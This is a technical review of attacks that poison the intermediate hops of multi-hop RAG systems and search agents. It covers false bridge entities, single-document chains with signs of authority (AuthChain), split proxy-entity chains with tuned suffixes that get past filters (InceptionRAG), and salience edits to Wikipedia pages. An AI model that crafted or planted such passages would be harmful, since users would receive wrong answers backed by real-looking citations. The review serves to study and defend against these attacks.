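# Poisoning the intermediate steps of multi-hop and agentic retrieval

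## How multi-hop retrieval works and where planted passages enter

Retrieval poisoning is an attack on question-answering systems that retrieve text before they answer. The attacker adds false text to a document collection, or to the open web, so that the system will retrieve it. The usual target is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and a language model writes an answer with them in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named this design, which combines the knowledge stored in a model's weights with a separate text store that operators can replace as the world changes. Anyone else who can write to that store can change the system's answers without altering the model.

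A basic RAG system has a document collection, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, scores each passage by how close its vector is to the question's, and passes only the top *k* (often five or ten) to the model.

A multi-hop question takes two or more lookups, called hops, and each hop after the first depends on a fact found earlier. An attacker who corrupts the first fact can therefore make the final answer wrong even when every page the system reads afterwards is genuine.

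### Why one search often fails

In an invented example, a user asks, "Where was the director of the film *Northern Lantern* born?" One page, about the film, names the director as Ada Moor. A second page, a short biography that never mentions the film, gives Moor's birthplace as the town of Hallin. Moor is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that one hop identifies and the next hop looks up. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used the term for Thom Yorke in the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?"

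Single-step retrieval searches once, using the user's question. Here that search will probably find the film page, along with pages about other films and perhaps about lanterns. Moor's biography shares almost no wording with the question, so it ranks low, and if it falls outside the top *k*, the model has to answer without it. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, found that single-step retrieval returned all the needed passages for only 7% of three-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, compared with 19% to 41% for methods that search repeatedly.

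Fetching more passages can supply missing evidence without improving accuracy much. On a small sample of MuSiQue questions that one search can answer, Kang and Li increased the number of retrieved passages from five to ten. The share of questions with all the needed evidence present rose from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 0.620 to 0.630. Accuracy reached 0.793 when they kept only the relevant passages from the ten, so irrelevant text lowers accuracy even when nobody planted it.

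### Searching in steps

One remedy is question decomposition, in which a language model splits the question into simpler ones. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025), the model writes all its sub-questions at the start. The system searches for each one separately, merges the results and re-ranks them against the original question. This suits comparisons such as "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" The question already names both planets, so the two searches can run in either order.

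Writing all the sub-questions in advance suits the *Northern Lantern* question less well. The first sub-question is easy ("Who directed *Northern Lantern*?"), but the second should contain Moor's name, which the system doesn't have yet. It can search with a vague phrase or guess a name, but Kang and Li found that a wrong guess in an advance plan misleads every later step. The system described in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) therefore writes all the sub-questions at once only for comparisons. For bridge questions, it writes them one at a time and includes each answer in the input for the next.

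That second procedure is a form of iterative retrieval, in which the system searches several times and uses earlier results to shape each new query. "Ada Moor" is a sub-answer, meaning an answer reached at an intermediate hop. "Where was Ada Moor born?" is a follow-up query, which the system writes itself after reading earlier results.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRCoT, a method that uses each sub-answer as the next search query. The system first searches with the whole question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "*Northern Lantern* was directed by Ada Moor", and the system searches with that sentence unedited. The model writes another sentence using the new paragraphs, and the loop continues until the model states an answer or the system reaches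 a limit of eight steps. A separate reading step then answers from everything collected. With GPT-3, the loop found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search, depending on the dataset. Because the sub-answer is also the query, an attacker who gets the model to write a false sentence also changes what the system searches for next.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the model more freedom by prompting it to alternate between a written thought, an action and the observation that the action returns. On HotpotQA questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within it, or finish with an answer. A run on the example might open the film page, note Moor's name, open Moor's page, look up "born" and finish with "Hallin". ReAct is an early search agent, a language model that decides when and what to search for and returns a short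 answer. Even with no attacker, 23% of a hand-labelled sample of wrong runs failed because a search returned nothing useful, and Yao and colleagues observed that the model then struggled to recover.

A deep research agent does all this at greater length, planning sub-questions, searching tens or hundreds of times and writing a long report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration (deciding which of the collected claims to accept) and report generation. Suppose a user asks for a report on the background of *Northern Lantern*'s director. The agent would plan to identify the director, find where she grew up, and look into film-making there. It can't write proper queries for the last step until the earlier ones return "Moor" and "Hallin", and it might then add sub-questions about the town.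 The birthplace may take up only half a sentence in the finished report, but it will have determined which pages the agent read for several later paragraphs.

### Where planted text can have an effect

A planted passage is text that an attacker adds to a corpus or web page so that a retrieval system will read it. Such text could matter at five places in the clean run of the example.

| Point | In the clean run | What a planted passage could change |
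|---|---|---|
| Retrieved set | The film page, then Moor's biography | Which passages reach the model |
| Sub-answer | "Ada Moor" | The fact carried into the next hop |
| Follow-up query | "Where was Ada Moor born?" | Which pages the system is able to find next |
| Plan | Director, then home town, then film-making there | Which sub-questions the agent adds, drops or rewords |
| Final synthesis | "Hallin", perhaps with a citation | Which of several conflicting claims the output states |

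Single-step retrieval exposes only the retrieved set and the final synthesis to planted passages. The middle three entry points exist because a multi-hop system acts on what it retrieves, and Luo and colleagues treat the loop from collected evidence back to planning as a separate trust boundary. For example, if a false page names the wrong director, an uncompromised search then returns an accurate biography of the wrong person.

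Exposure happens when the retriever returns a planted passage and the model sees it. Adoption happens when the system states the planted claim as its own conclusion, which goes beyond retrieving, citing or mentioning it. An exposed system can still recover before adoption by returning to the correct line of reasoning.

### The two conditions for classic poisoning

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the standard account of the attack on single-step systems. The attacker chooses a question *Q* and a wrong answer *R*, then adds a few passages to the collection. Each passage *P* has to meet two conditions:

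- The retrieval condition: *P* is among the top *k* passages that the retriever returns for *Q*.
- The generation condition: the model answers *R* when it receives *P* as context for *Q*.

The goals of ranking high in retrieval and supporting a false answer can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer. For an attacker who cannot inspect the retriever, they used the question as the first part.

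Their baselines show that neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with a Wikipedia corpus, the retriever returned bare copies of the question every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Text optimised only to draw out the false answer never reached the model, and the attacker's answer appeared in 2% of cases. Passages built for both conditions produced it in 97%. The generation condition is less demanding than it may appear because it tests *P* as the only context, while in use *P* may share the context with genuine passages that contradict it.

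PoisonedRAG did about as well on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, but that result is weak evidence about multi-hop retrieval. In the standard set-up, the system searched once, with the full question, and the planted passages directly supported a false final answer, so the model did not need to work through either hop.

Luo and colleagues name three assumptions in this line of work that fail for deep research agents. The first is that the attacker knows the query, but the agent writes and keeps rewriting its own queries, so the attacker knows at most the topic. The second, made by some attacks, is that the attacker has access to the retriever, but on the open web a commercial search engine does the ranking. The third is that retrieval happens only once. The first assumption is already a problem in simpler systems. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang,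 Xin and colleagues (2025) tested existing attacks on a chat system that rewrites each question in light of the conversation. The attacks worked less well, which they attributed to the planted texts matching the original questions rather than the rewritten ones.

In a multi-hop system, the conditions apply to the individual hop. The retriever has to return the planted passage for some query that the system issues, and the model has to take a sub-answer or a new query from it. The resulting error then has to last until the output. Later searches make this harder by giving the system chances to recover, but it is also easier in that the passage need not be relevant to the user's question as a whole. In the example, a page that corrupts the first hop only has to be about who directed a film and need not mention birthplaces.

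### What attackers may be able to do

Luo and colleagues grade attackers by what they can control. The weakest attackers who plant content can publish their own pages, but they don't know the user's queries and can't control search rankings, so a new page must compete for a place in the results. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 23 assume this attacker.

A stronger attacker edits pages that already exist, such as forum threads, reviews or encyclopedia entries. These pages may already rank well, in which case the false text does too. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, described as conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Only three of the 34 studies consider such attackers. Two studies consider an attacker who can insert entries directly into search results, through an advertising slot, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool.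 That attacker can add false text to the results of every query the agent sends, without having to make it rank well.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. In a white-box setting, the attacker can inspect parts of it, typically the retriever's parameters. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks that access but may still learn a good deal. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that several commercial services display their intermediate reasoning and search queries. An attacker who can guess what a user will ask can put the same question to the service and read the follow-up queries. The "unknown query" assumption is therefore weaker than it looks for predictable questions, and probably more realistic for long, idiosyncratic research requests.

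### Datasets and measures

Most experiments on multi-hop poisoning use the same three question sets. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some go through a bridge entity, and others compare two named things. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates, each with the chain of facts that leads to its answer. Several ask about film directors, much like the *Northern Lantern* question. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, made by joining single-hop questions so that each step needs the answer to the one before.

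The choice of dataset affects how much harm an attack appears to do. Trivedi and colleagues note that if a system gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *k* hops with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>; at 90% per hop, three hops come to about 73%. But some questions can be answered without completing every hop. In one HotpotQA example, the reader is meant to identify an author from a clue and then name the author's famous satirical novel. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without using the clue. Poisoning the first hop of such a question might do nothing, and the system would look robust only because it had skipped that hop. MuSiQue's construction filters out many of these questions, so it is a better test of an attack on an early hop.

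Studies also differ in how they measure an attack's success. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs whose output contains what the attacker wanted. It suits targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, so the natural measure is the drop in accuracy from a clean run.

The drop in accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) can differ widely. Choi and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against a ReAct agent using Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA. The share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 68% to 44%, but only 8% contained the attacker's answer. At most a third of the runs that lost the correct answer therefore gave the attacker's answer, and the rest ended in a different error or no answer. A reader who saw only the ASR would think the attack had almost no effect.

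ASR can also overstate an attack's success. Zou and colleagues count a success when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output as a substring. Their manual check gave similar figures for short answers, though for GPT-4 the rate dropped from 97% to 92%. An output such as "one page gives Corvik, but Moor was born in Hallin" would count as a success for an attacker promoting Corvik, and also as a correct answer if accuracy is measured by matching text. Short answers seldom take that form, but research reports often do because they discuss sources that disagree. Counting mentions or citations in reports can therefore greatly overstate how often they adopt the attacker's answer. Luo and colleagues found more than ten mutually incompatible success measures across their 34 studies, so two papers that each report a 40% success rate may be describing quite different amounts of harm.

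## Replacing the bridge entity

An attacker can corrupt an early hop by getting the system to accept the wrong person, place or thing as the bridge entity. In the *Northern Lantern* example, suppose the attacker plants one short passage, written like a film festival listing, that credits the film to Ivo Kern. Kern is another director, and a genuine biography in the collection gives his birthplace as Corvik. The attacker doesn't change that biography or write anything about birthplaces.

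| Step | Clean run | Poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| First query | "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?" | "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?" |
| Passage the model relies on | The film's page | The planted listing |
| First sub-answer | Ada Moor | Ivo Kern |
| Follow-up query | "Where was Ada Moor born?" | "Where was Ivo Kern born?" |
| Passage the model relies on | Moor's biography | Kern's biography |
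| Final answer | Hallin | Corvik |
| Citation | Moor's biography, accurate | Kern's biography, accurate |

The runs diverge at the first sub-answer, and every later step in the poisoned run works correctly. The system asks where Kern was born and gets the right answer. It probably won't retrieve Moor's biography, because no query contains her name. The film's page could still expose the error, but nothing prompts the system to check it again.

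Systems make the same mistake without an attacker. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that builds each new search from the previous sub-answer. In one four-hop question, the correct chain runs from California to Samuel Brannan, then Sacramento, then Rio Linda. At the second hop, the system accepted an unsupported name, Francis J. Banfield. It then went on to New York City, finding evidence consistent with the wrong name along the way, and answered "New Jersey".

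Some designs would make a false bridge harder to correct. The pipeline in *RASER* (2026) instructs the model that writes the final answer to treat the bridge entities as authoritative. It discards a proposed bridge if fewer than 5% of the newly retrieved passages mention it, but Kern would pass this check because a search for him returns pages about him. *BridgeRAG* (2026) ranks second-hop pages by how well they fit both the question and the passage found at the first hop. This makes the search more precise when the first-hop passage is genuine, but a planted one would move Kern's biography up the ranking.

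### First hop, last hop or final answer

The attacker could also get "Corvik" into the output by corrupting the last hop with a passage that gives Moor the wrong birthplace, or by stating the false final answer outright, as the PoisonedRAG passages do.

| | False first hop | False last hop | False final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claim | Kern directed *Northern Lantern* | Moor was born in Corvik | The director of *Northern Lantern* was born in Corvik |
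| Query it has to rank for | "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?" | "Where was Ada Moor born?" | The user's whole question |
| Genuine evidence against it | The film's page | Moor's biography | The film's page and Moor's biography, read together |
| Page behind the final citation | A genuine page about the wrong person | The planted page | The planted page |

An attack that plants a false first hop depends on two retrievals, but the attacker has to arrange only the first. The attacker therefore has less control over the final answer. To make the system answer "Corvik", the attacker needs a real director who was born there and whose biography the retriever can find. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can use almost any director.

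A false final answer is harder to detect in multi-hop questions because no single genuine page contradicts it, so the model has to combine two pages to see that it is false. *DRNOISE* (2026) sets up this situation for research agents with a collection that holds two separate sets of records, each leading indirectly to the correct answer, and one document that states a false answer directly. A lone false passage can still fail to mislead the model. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduces the AuthChain attack, attributes such failures partly to models favouring answers that several retrieved pages share and that match what they learned in training.

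The three attacks also differ in how many questions they affect. A false director credit affects any question that goes through the film's director, such as one about the director's birthplace, age or film school. A false birthplace for Moor affects any question about where she was born, however the user identifies her. The false final answer affects little beyond the one question it was written for. An attacker who knows a user's topic but can't predict the wording of the question would therefore do better with one of the first two.

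The false first hop is the hardest attack for a reader to catch by checking citations. If the system cites only its source for the birthplace, the reader opens an authentic biography and finds "Corvik" in it. The only visible sign of the attack is that the biography doesn't mention *Northern Lantern*. If the system also cites a source for the director, the reader reaches the planted listing and can compare it with the film's page. In the other two attacks, the final citation leads to the planted page. That page supports the answer, so a reader who checks only for support will accept it, but one who looks for a second source has a good chance of finding the contradiction.

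### When the substitution fails

The most obvious obstacle to the attack is the genuine film page. It closely matches the query "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?", so a retriever that returns five or ten passages will probably return it alongside the planted listing. The model then receives two names for the director and has to choose one or search again. A poisoned first hop is most dangerous when the genuine page is missing, badly written or ranked too low to be read.

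The model may also know the bridge entity already. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) measured how far models follow text that contradicts their training. They took MuSiQue questions, replaced every answer in the chain with an invented one, and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. With the original paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer 59.1% of the time. With the rewritten ones, it gave the expected invented answer 50.9% of the time. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 35.0% and 24.8%. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised facts, though some of it may come from questions the models had been answering from memory. Either way, prior knowledge gave limited protection, and a model would have no memory of an obscure film's director to fall back on. The test also favoured the false text, because the models were told to use only the paragraphs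 and saw no genuine ones.

Sometimes the false entity doesn't fit the rest of the question. If the user had asked where "the woman who directed *Northern Lantern*" was born, a biography that calls Kern "he" would give the system a reason to go back. The next hop can also reach a dead end, because there may be no page that gives Kern's birthplace. Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, found many such dead ends in systems that retrieve from a graph of entities and links. They collected two-hop questions that a system got wrong because of poisoning, then checked each hop separately. Their check flagged 71% to 83% of the questions, depending on the system and dataset. In at least 70% of the flagged cases a hop had no answer, and in the rest it had more than one. Their results don't separate first-hop from second-hop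 poisoning. But the system had already got all of these questions wrong, so a dead end evidently doesn't restore the correct answer, and mainly hinders an attacker who wanted a particular wrong one.

A substitution can also succeed without changing the final answer. If Kern came from Hallin too, the system would still give the right town after identifying the wrong director. This is more likely when the question asks for something broad, such as a country.

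Finally, the system may never use the bridge, as with the HotpotQA question about the satirical novel. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, call this a "reasoning shortcut" and found that 26 of the 50 HotpotQA bridge questions they sampled had one.

Language models take these shortcuts too. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave Llama-2-13B questions without the paragraph containing the bridge. It still scored 44.2 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 68.7 on a set with all paragraphs present. A false last-hop passage would easily mislead a system that answers this way, because the system doesn't check that the passage is about the right person.

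### Experiments with distractor chains

Jiang and Bansal designed their attack to exploit that weakness. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer, and replaced the bridge entity with an unrelated name. One question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The genuine paragraph says that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai, and the altered copy puts a differently named company in Delhi. Warrier never worked for the second company, so the copy doesn't contradict the correct answer, and only a model that ignores the employer should answer Delhi.

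With four altered copies for each answer paragraph, a standard model of the time gave exactly correct answers 26.7% of the time, down from 42.3%. When it switched from right to wrong, its new answer overlapped one of the altered paragraphs in 96% of cases. Jiang and Bansal's paragraphs mislead systems that skip the bridge, which makes them nearly the reverse of the Kern attack, where a false director credit misleads systems that follow the bridge.

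By 2024 the older attack had stopped working on language models. When Bhuiya and colleagues tried it on two Llama-2 models and Mixtral, no score fell. They then wrote pairs of fake paragraphs linked by a false bridge entity. One question asks how many people can sit in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The first fake paragraph says that the team played its *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that this arena has 4,500 seats. The genuine paragraphs are still provided, and a reader who notices the difference between "home" and "playoff" can answer correctly.

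These chains misled the models. GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4, tested on 250 questions, lost 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four. The questions are somewhat tricky for people too. Five volunteers who read short extracts averaged 70.6% correct, but Bhuiya and colleagues report no comparable score for volunteers who saw only the genuine text.

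Bhuiya and colleagues made two further comparisons that help isolate the effect of the false bridge. They first compared linked pairs of fake paragraphs with paragraphs taken from different pairs, which address both hops but don't connect. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points with linked paragraphs and 7.0 with unlinked ones. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-70B (15.6 and 12.8), and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unlinked paragraphs. In the second comparison, every fake paragraph addressed only the second hop. GPT-3.5 then lost 16.1 points rather than 24.4, and all the other language models tested also lost less. False first-hop text therefore seems to add harm, but the evidence that it has to form a complete chain is mixed.

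Yun and colleagues extended the idea to longer questions and newer models. They added one distractor chain for each hop to their rewritten MuSiQue paragraphs, so a three-hop question comes with chains that leave the correct path at the first, second and third hops. The distractors lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by another 5.5 points. They report a further drop of 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their main results list a lower score for what appears to be the same condition, which would make the drop 6.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 43.5% of two-hop questions correctly and 31.1% of four-hop questions. The longer questions have more distractors as well as more hops, so that decline has at least two possible causes. They report scores by question length, not by the hop where a misleading chain begins, so their results don't show whether chains that begin at early hops do more damage than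 those that begin later.

All of these experiments give the model a fixed set of paragraphs, so a false sub-answer cannot change what a retriever returns, and the model still sees whatever genuine evidence for each hop survives the rewriting. In the Kern attack, by contrast, the retriever no longer returns Moor's biography.

### The closest test on a search agent

In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an error at one hop change the next search. They wrote three-hop questions about companies and medicines, each following a chain of Wikipedia pages, and edited the pages to make the agent pick the wrong entity at one of the hops. The edits move sentences, change emphasis and hedging, or insert a true sentence that makes another entity look relevant, but they add no false statements. In their illustration, a user asks what reverses the active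 ingredient of the blood thinner Pradaxa. The edited text gives prominence to warfarin, a different blood thinner, so the agent looks up how to reverse warfarin and answers "vitamin K" instead of the correct drug, idarucizumab.

The main experiment used a ReAct agent running GPT-5.1 on 144 questions, all of which it had answered correctly by the intended route before the attack. After the edits, the agent searched for a wrong entity in 120 runs (83.3%) and for the attacker's chosen entity in 75 (52.1%). Its final answer changed in 91 (63.2%). If all 91 were among the 120 runs with a wrong search, about three-quarters of those 120 ended in a changed answer. In the rest, the agent either recovered or reached the right answer by the wrong route.

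Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions by how closely the false entity's role matched the true one's. As the Kern example suggests, the agent went wrong more often when the match was closer. It did so in 95.8% of runs when the two entities had the same kind of role, and in 68.8% when their roles were distant.

The set-up favoured the attacker, who could edit existing pages, try up to six edits per question, and watch the agent's next search after each one. The main experiment also matched searches to page titles, so the edited page didn't have to compete for a place in the results. When Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary retriever that returned three pages, the share of wrong turns fell to 75.0%. Without further changes, pages edited against GPT-5.1's ReAct agent also misled other models and agent designs in 48% to 68% of runs.

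A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a wrong hop. One question in the benchmark depends on the stock exchange where the insurer AXA lists its shares. Before any editing, the page names both New York and Euronext Paris, but the benchmark accepts only New York. If the edits steer an agent to Euronext Paris, it hasn't accepted anything false. The 95.8% figure comes from questions where the rival entity had the same kind of role as the correct one, and some of those may be ambiguous in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that diverting one hop can redirect an agent's searches and change its answer, but weaker evidence about how often an agent would believe a plain falsehood such as "Ivo Kern directed *Northern Lantern*".

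### Whether a model corrects a false sub-answer

A model that has written down a false sub-answer might still notice the error. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this without retrieval. They gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up entities and a question that took two to six lookups. After the model wrote a correct chain of steps, they changed the entity named in one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The true fact for that step was still in the prompt.

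The 4-billion-parameter model continued from the false entity to the predicted wrong answer in 88.2% of 873 trials, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so in 67.6%. These models rarely went back to check a step that they appeared to have written themselves. Checking is less likely here than it might be in a real system, because the facts are nonsense words and nothing about a false entity looks odd. Larger models may also reread more. Still, the result suggests that if the first sub-answer is "Ivo Kern", having the film's page in its input may not be enough for the model to correct it.

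### An experiment that would isolate the bridge

Few studies corrupt only the bridge and leave everything after it genuine. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses 1,100 two-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but its edits replace the final answer. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses an invented stand-in entity and splits the false links across passages, so the attacker also writes the text that contains the wrong answer. Bhuiya and colleagues likewise supply false text for both hops. None of these experiments measures what happens when one false statement leads a system to genuine pages about the wrong entity.

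A direct test could start from MuSiQue, which includes the sub-questions and their answers. For each question, the researcher would choose a substitute bridge of the same type whose real page leads to a different answer. The researcher would then write three planted passages of similar length, all aimed at that wrong answer: one that corrupts the first hop, one that corrupts the last, and one that states the false answer directly. A fourth passage would mention the substitute harmlessly, for instance by saying that Kern attended the film's premiere, to show how much of the effect comes from the name appearing at all.

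The researcher would run each version twice, once with the genuine first-hop page in the collection and once without it, and would exclude questions that the system can answer with no documents or with the bridge page removed. For each run, they would record whether the retriever returned the planted passage, what the first sub-answer was, what the system searched for next, which pages it cited and what it finally answered. These records would show whether an attack failed because the passage never reached the model, because the model rejected it, or because the system later corrected a false sub-answer.

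The data from *CRiT-QA* could supply part of the answer sooner. Each of its distractor chains leaves the correct path at a known hop and ends in its own wrong answer. Matching the models' wrong answers to those chains would show which hop misled them.

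## False reasoning chains in one passage or split across several

An attacker who plants one false fact, as in the Kern attack, can produce only a wrong answer that some genuine page supports. An attacker who also writes the remaining steps can choose any final answer, but must plant more false text. AuthChain puts all the steps in a single document, while InceptionRAG splits them between two passages, neither of which states the false conclusion.

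### One document that covers every hop

*One Shot Dominance* builds the AuthChain document in three stages. A language model first extracts the fact sought in the question, the entities mentioned and the relations between them. For the *Northern Lantern* question, these would be a birthplace, the film and its director, and the relations "directed" and "was born in". The model then writes a passage giving the false answer and revises it until it passes a check that it covers every entity and relation. The last stage adds signs of authority, such as an endorsement from a relevant institution and a recent date. A finished document might name the director, give her birthplace as Corvik and cite a film archive's latest records.

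Covering the whole question helps the document rank highly and gives the model everything in one place, whereas each genuine page may hold only half of the answer. The signs of authority are meant to outweigh what the model remembers. They were tested on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When three-quarters of the supplied documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time if the false documents were plain and 46.1% if they carried signs of authority.

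The main test used 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted document per question and five retrieved passages. AuthChain's attack success rate was 85% to 90% across six models. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, reached 49% to 69%. HijackRAG, which plants an instruction to give the attacker's answer, reached 22% to 77%. The retriever returned each attack's document at least 98% of the time, so the differences came from how the models responded to the text.

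AuthChain works on multi-hop questions, but its advantage over PoisonedRAG doesn't seem to depend on them. Averaged over the six models, it beat PoisonedRAG by 27.5 percentage points on HotpotQA, and by 21.7 and 36.7 points on two single-hop datasets, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO (a set of web-search questions). On HotpotQA, documents with only the signs of authority averaged 77%, slightly more than the 73% for documents with only the chain of evidence. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the system searched once and the poisoned document stated the final answer, so the results don't show whether AuthChain could mislead a system that looks up each hop separately.

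In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran AuthChain on HotpotQA with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured a lower ASR of 67% to 70%. On Llama-3-8B, which both teams tested, the rate was 69%, compared with 85% in *One Shot Dominance*. Retrieval can't explain the gap, because Lu and colleagues searched a collection of only 200 genuine passages and nearly always retrieved planted text. Some of the gap may come from how the teams counted successes. *One Shot Dominance* counts any output that contains the false answer, while Lu and colleagues had a model judge whether the output adopted it.

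An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether researchers count every output that contains the attacker's answer or only those that endorse it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs, but their judge counted only 35 as endorsing it and marked 9 as uncertain.

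Paraphrasing HotpotQA questions had little effect on AuthChain, whose ASR stayed between 86% and 91%. But three rounds of related dialogue before the question lowered its ASR on GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61%, possibly because the dialogue contained support for the correct answer.

### A conclusion that neither passage states

The example in *InceptionRAG* starts from the question of which country won the 2018 World Cup. The correct answer is France, and the attacker wants "Argentina". The attacker first chooses a proxy entity, a stand-in of the same kind as the thing the user asked about. Here the proxy is the winner of the 2016 Olympic Games. The attacker then plants two passages:

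- The attribute document attaches the false answer to the proxy: Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games.
- The bridge document links the proxy to the user's question: the same team won the 2016 Olympic Games and the 2018 World Cup. It doesn't name the team.

A model that accepts both passages can infer that Argentina won the World Cup, although neither passage contains that claim. A filter that checks passages one at a time therefore won't find a false claim about who won.

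In this example the attribute document is itself false, since Brazil won the men's football tournament at those Games, and a model might have learned that in training. The attack can avoid this problem by inventing the proxy, because a model won't have learned facts about something that doesn't exist. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, the attack uses a made-up series called *Seattle Fire*.

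The attack's objective is the product of two probabilities. For a question *Q* and a false answer *R*, the attacker tries to maximise

Pr(the retriever returns both passages for *Q*) × Pr(the model answers *R*, given *Q* and the passages left after filtering).

The attack fails if either factor is low. If the retriever finds only the bridge document, the model gets the claim that the two teams are the same but not the team's name. If it finds only the attribute document, nothing connects Argentina's supposed Olympic win to the World Cup. A filter that removes either document should have the same effect.

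### How much the split contributes

In the main experiments, the model received ten passages, at most two of them planted. With no filter, the attack success rate (ASR) on Gemini-2.0-Flash was 88.0% on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS-MARCO. *InceptionRAG* then tested five filters that remove suspicious passages before the model answers. The table gives the ASR for the new attack and for the best of three earlier ones (PoisonedRAG, HijackRAG and a simple planted instruction).

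| Filter | What it tries to remove | Natural Questions: InceptionRAG | Natural Questions: best earlier attack | HotpotQA: InceptionRAG | HotpotQA: best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 88.0% | 55.3% | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| AVFilter | Passages that draw unusually high attention from the model | 72.3% | 16.7% | 75.3% | 49.0% |
| FilterRAG | Passages crowded with words from the question | 40.6% | 23.3% | 15.3% | 32.0% |
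| MIS | Passages that contradict the others | 56.5% | 32.0% | 78.6% | 65.0% |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges likely to mislead | 48.0% | 9.6% | 51.0% | 14.4% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of unusually similar passages | 28.9% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 22.0% |

On Natural Questions, the attack did best against AVFilter, the attention-based filter, with a bypass rate of 90.4% compared with at most 51.6% for earlier attacks. The bypass rate is the percentage of attacks successful without a filter that still succeed with one. This definition implies that about 80% of all attacks succeeded against AVFilter, but the reported figure is 72.3%. Either the 90.4% or the 72.3% may therefore be wrong, though the lead over earlier attacks is large in both cases.

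RAGDefender was much more effective, possibly because the two passages have to resemble each other. Both discuss the proxy and have to rank for the same question.

The logical structure accounts for only part of these results. The attacker also adds a short phrase, called a suffix, to each passage. One suffix presents the attribute document as authoritative, and the other presses the model to treat the two entities as the same. Without suffixes, the ASR on Gemini-2.0-Flash fell from 88.0% to 42.0% on Natural Questions and from 90.3% to 66.0% on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset. PoisonedRAG, which supports the false answer directly, reached 76.2% on HotpotQA with the same number of planted passages. Splitting the claim therefore achieved a higher ASR than stating it directly on HotpotQA only when the attacker added the suffixes.

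The attacker could also adjust the suffixes for each question, using up to 25 trial queries to the target system. With one fixed pair of suffixes for every question, the ASR was 50.0% on Natural Questions and 65.0% on HotpotQA, little or no better than with no suffixes. Most of the gain therefore came from repeated attempts. The comparison with earlier attacks is somewhat uneven because, as *InceptionRAG* describes them, they use templates or text prepared in advance.

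It is also unclear how often the models made the intended inference. In the paper's worked examples, each planted text opens with the user's question, and the attribute document then gives the false answer. A model could simply pair the question with that answer without using the bridge document. Consistent with this explanation, raising the number of attribute documents from one to five, with a single bridge document, increased the ASR on MS-MARCO from 84% to 97%. *InceptionRAG* reports no run with the attribute document alone, which would be the obvious check.

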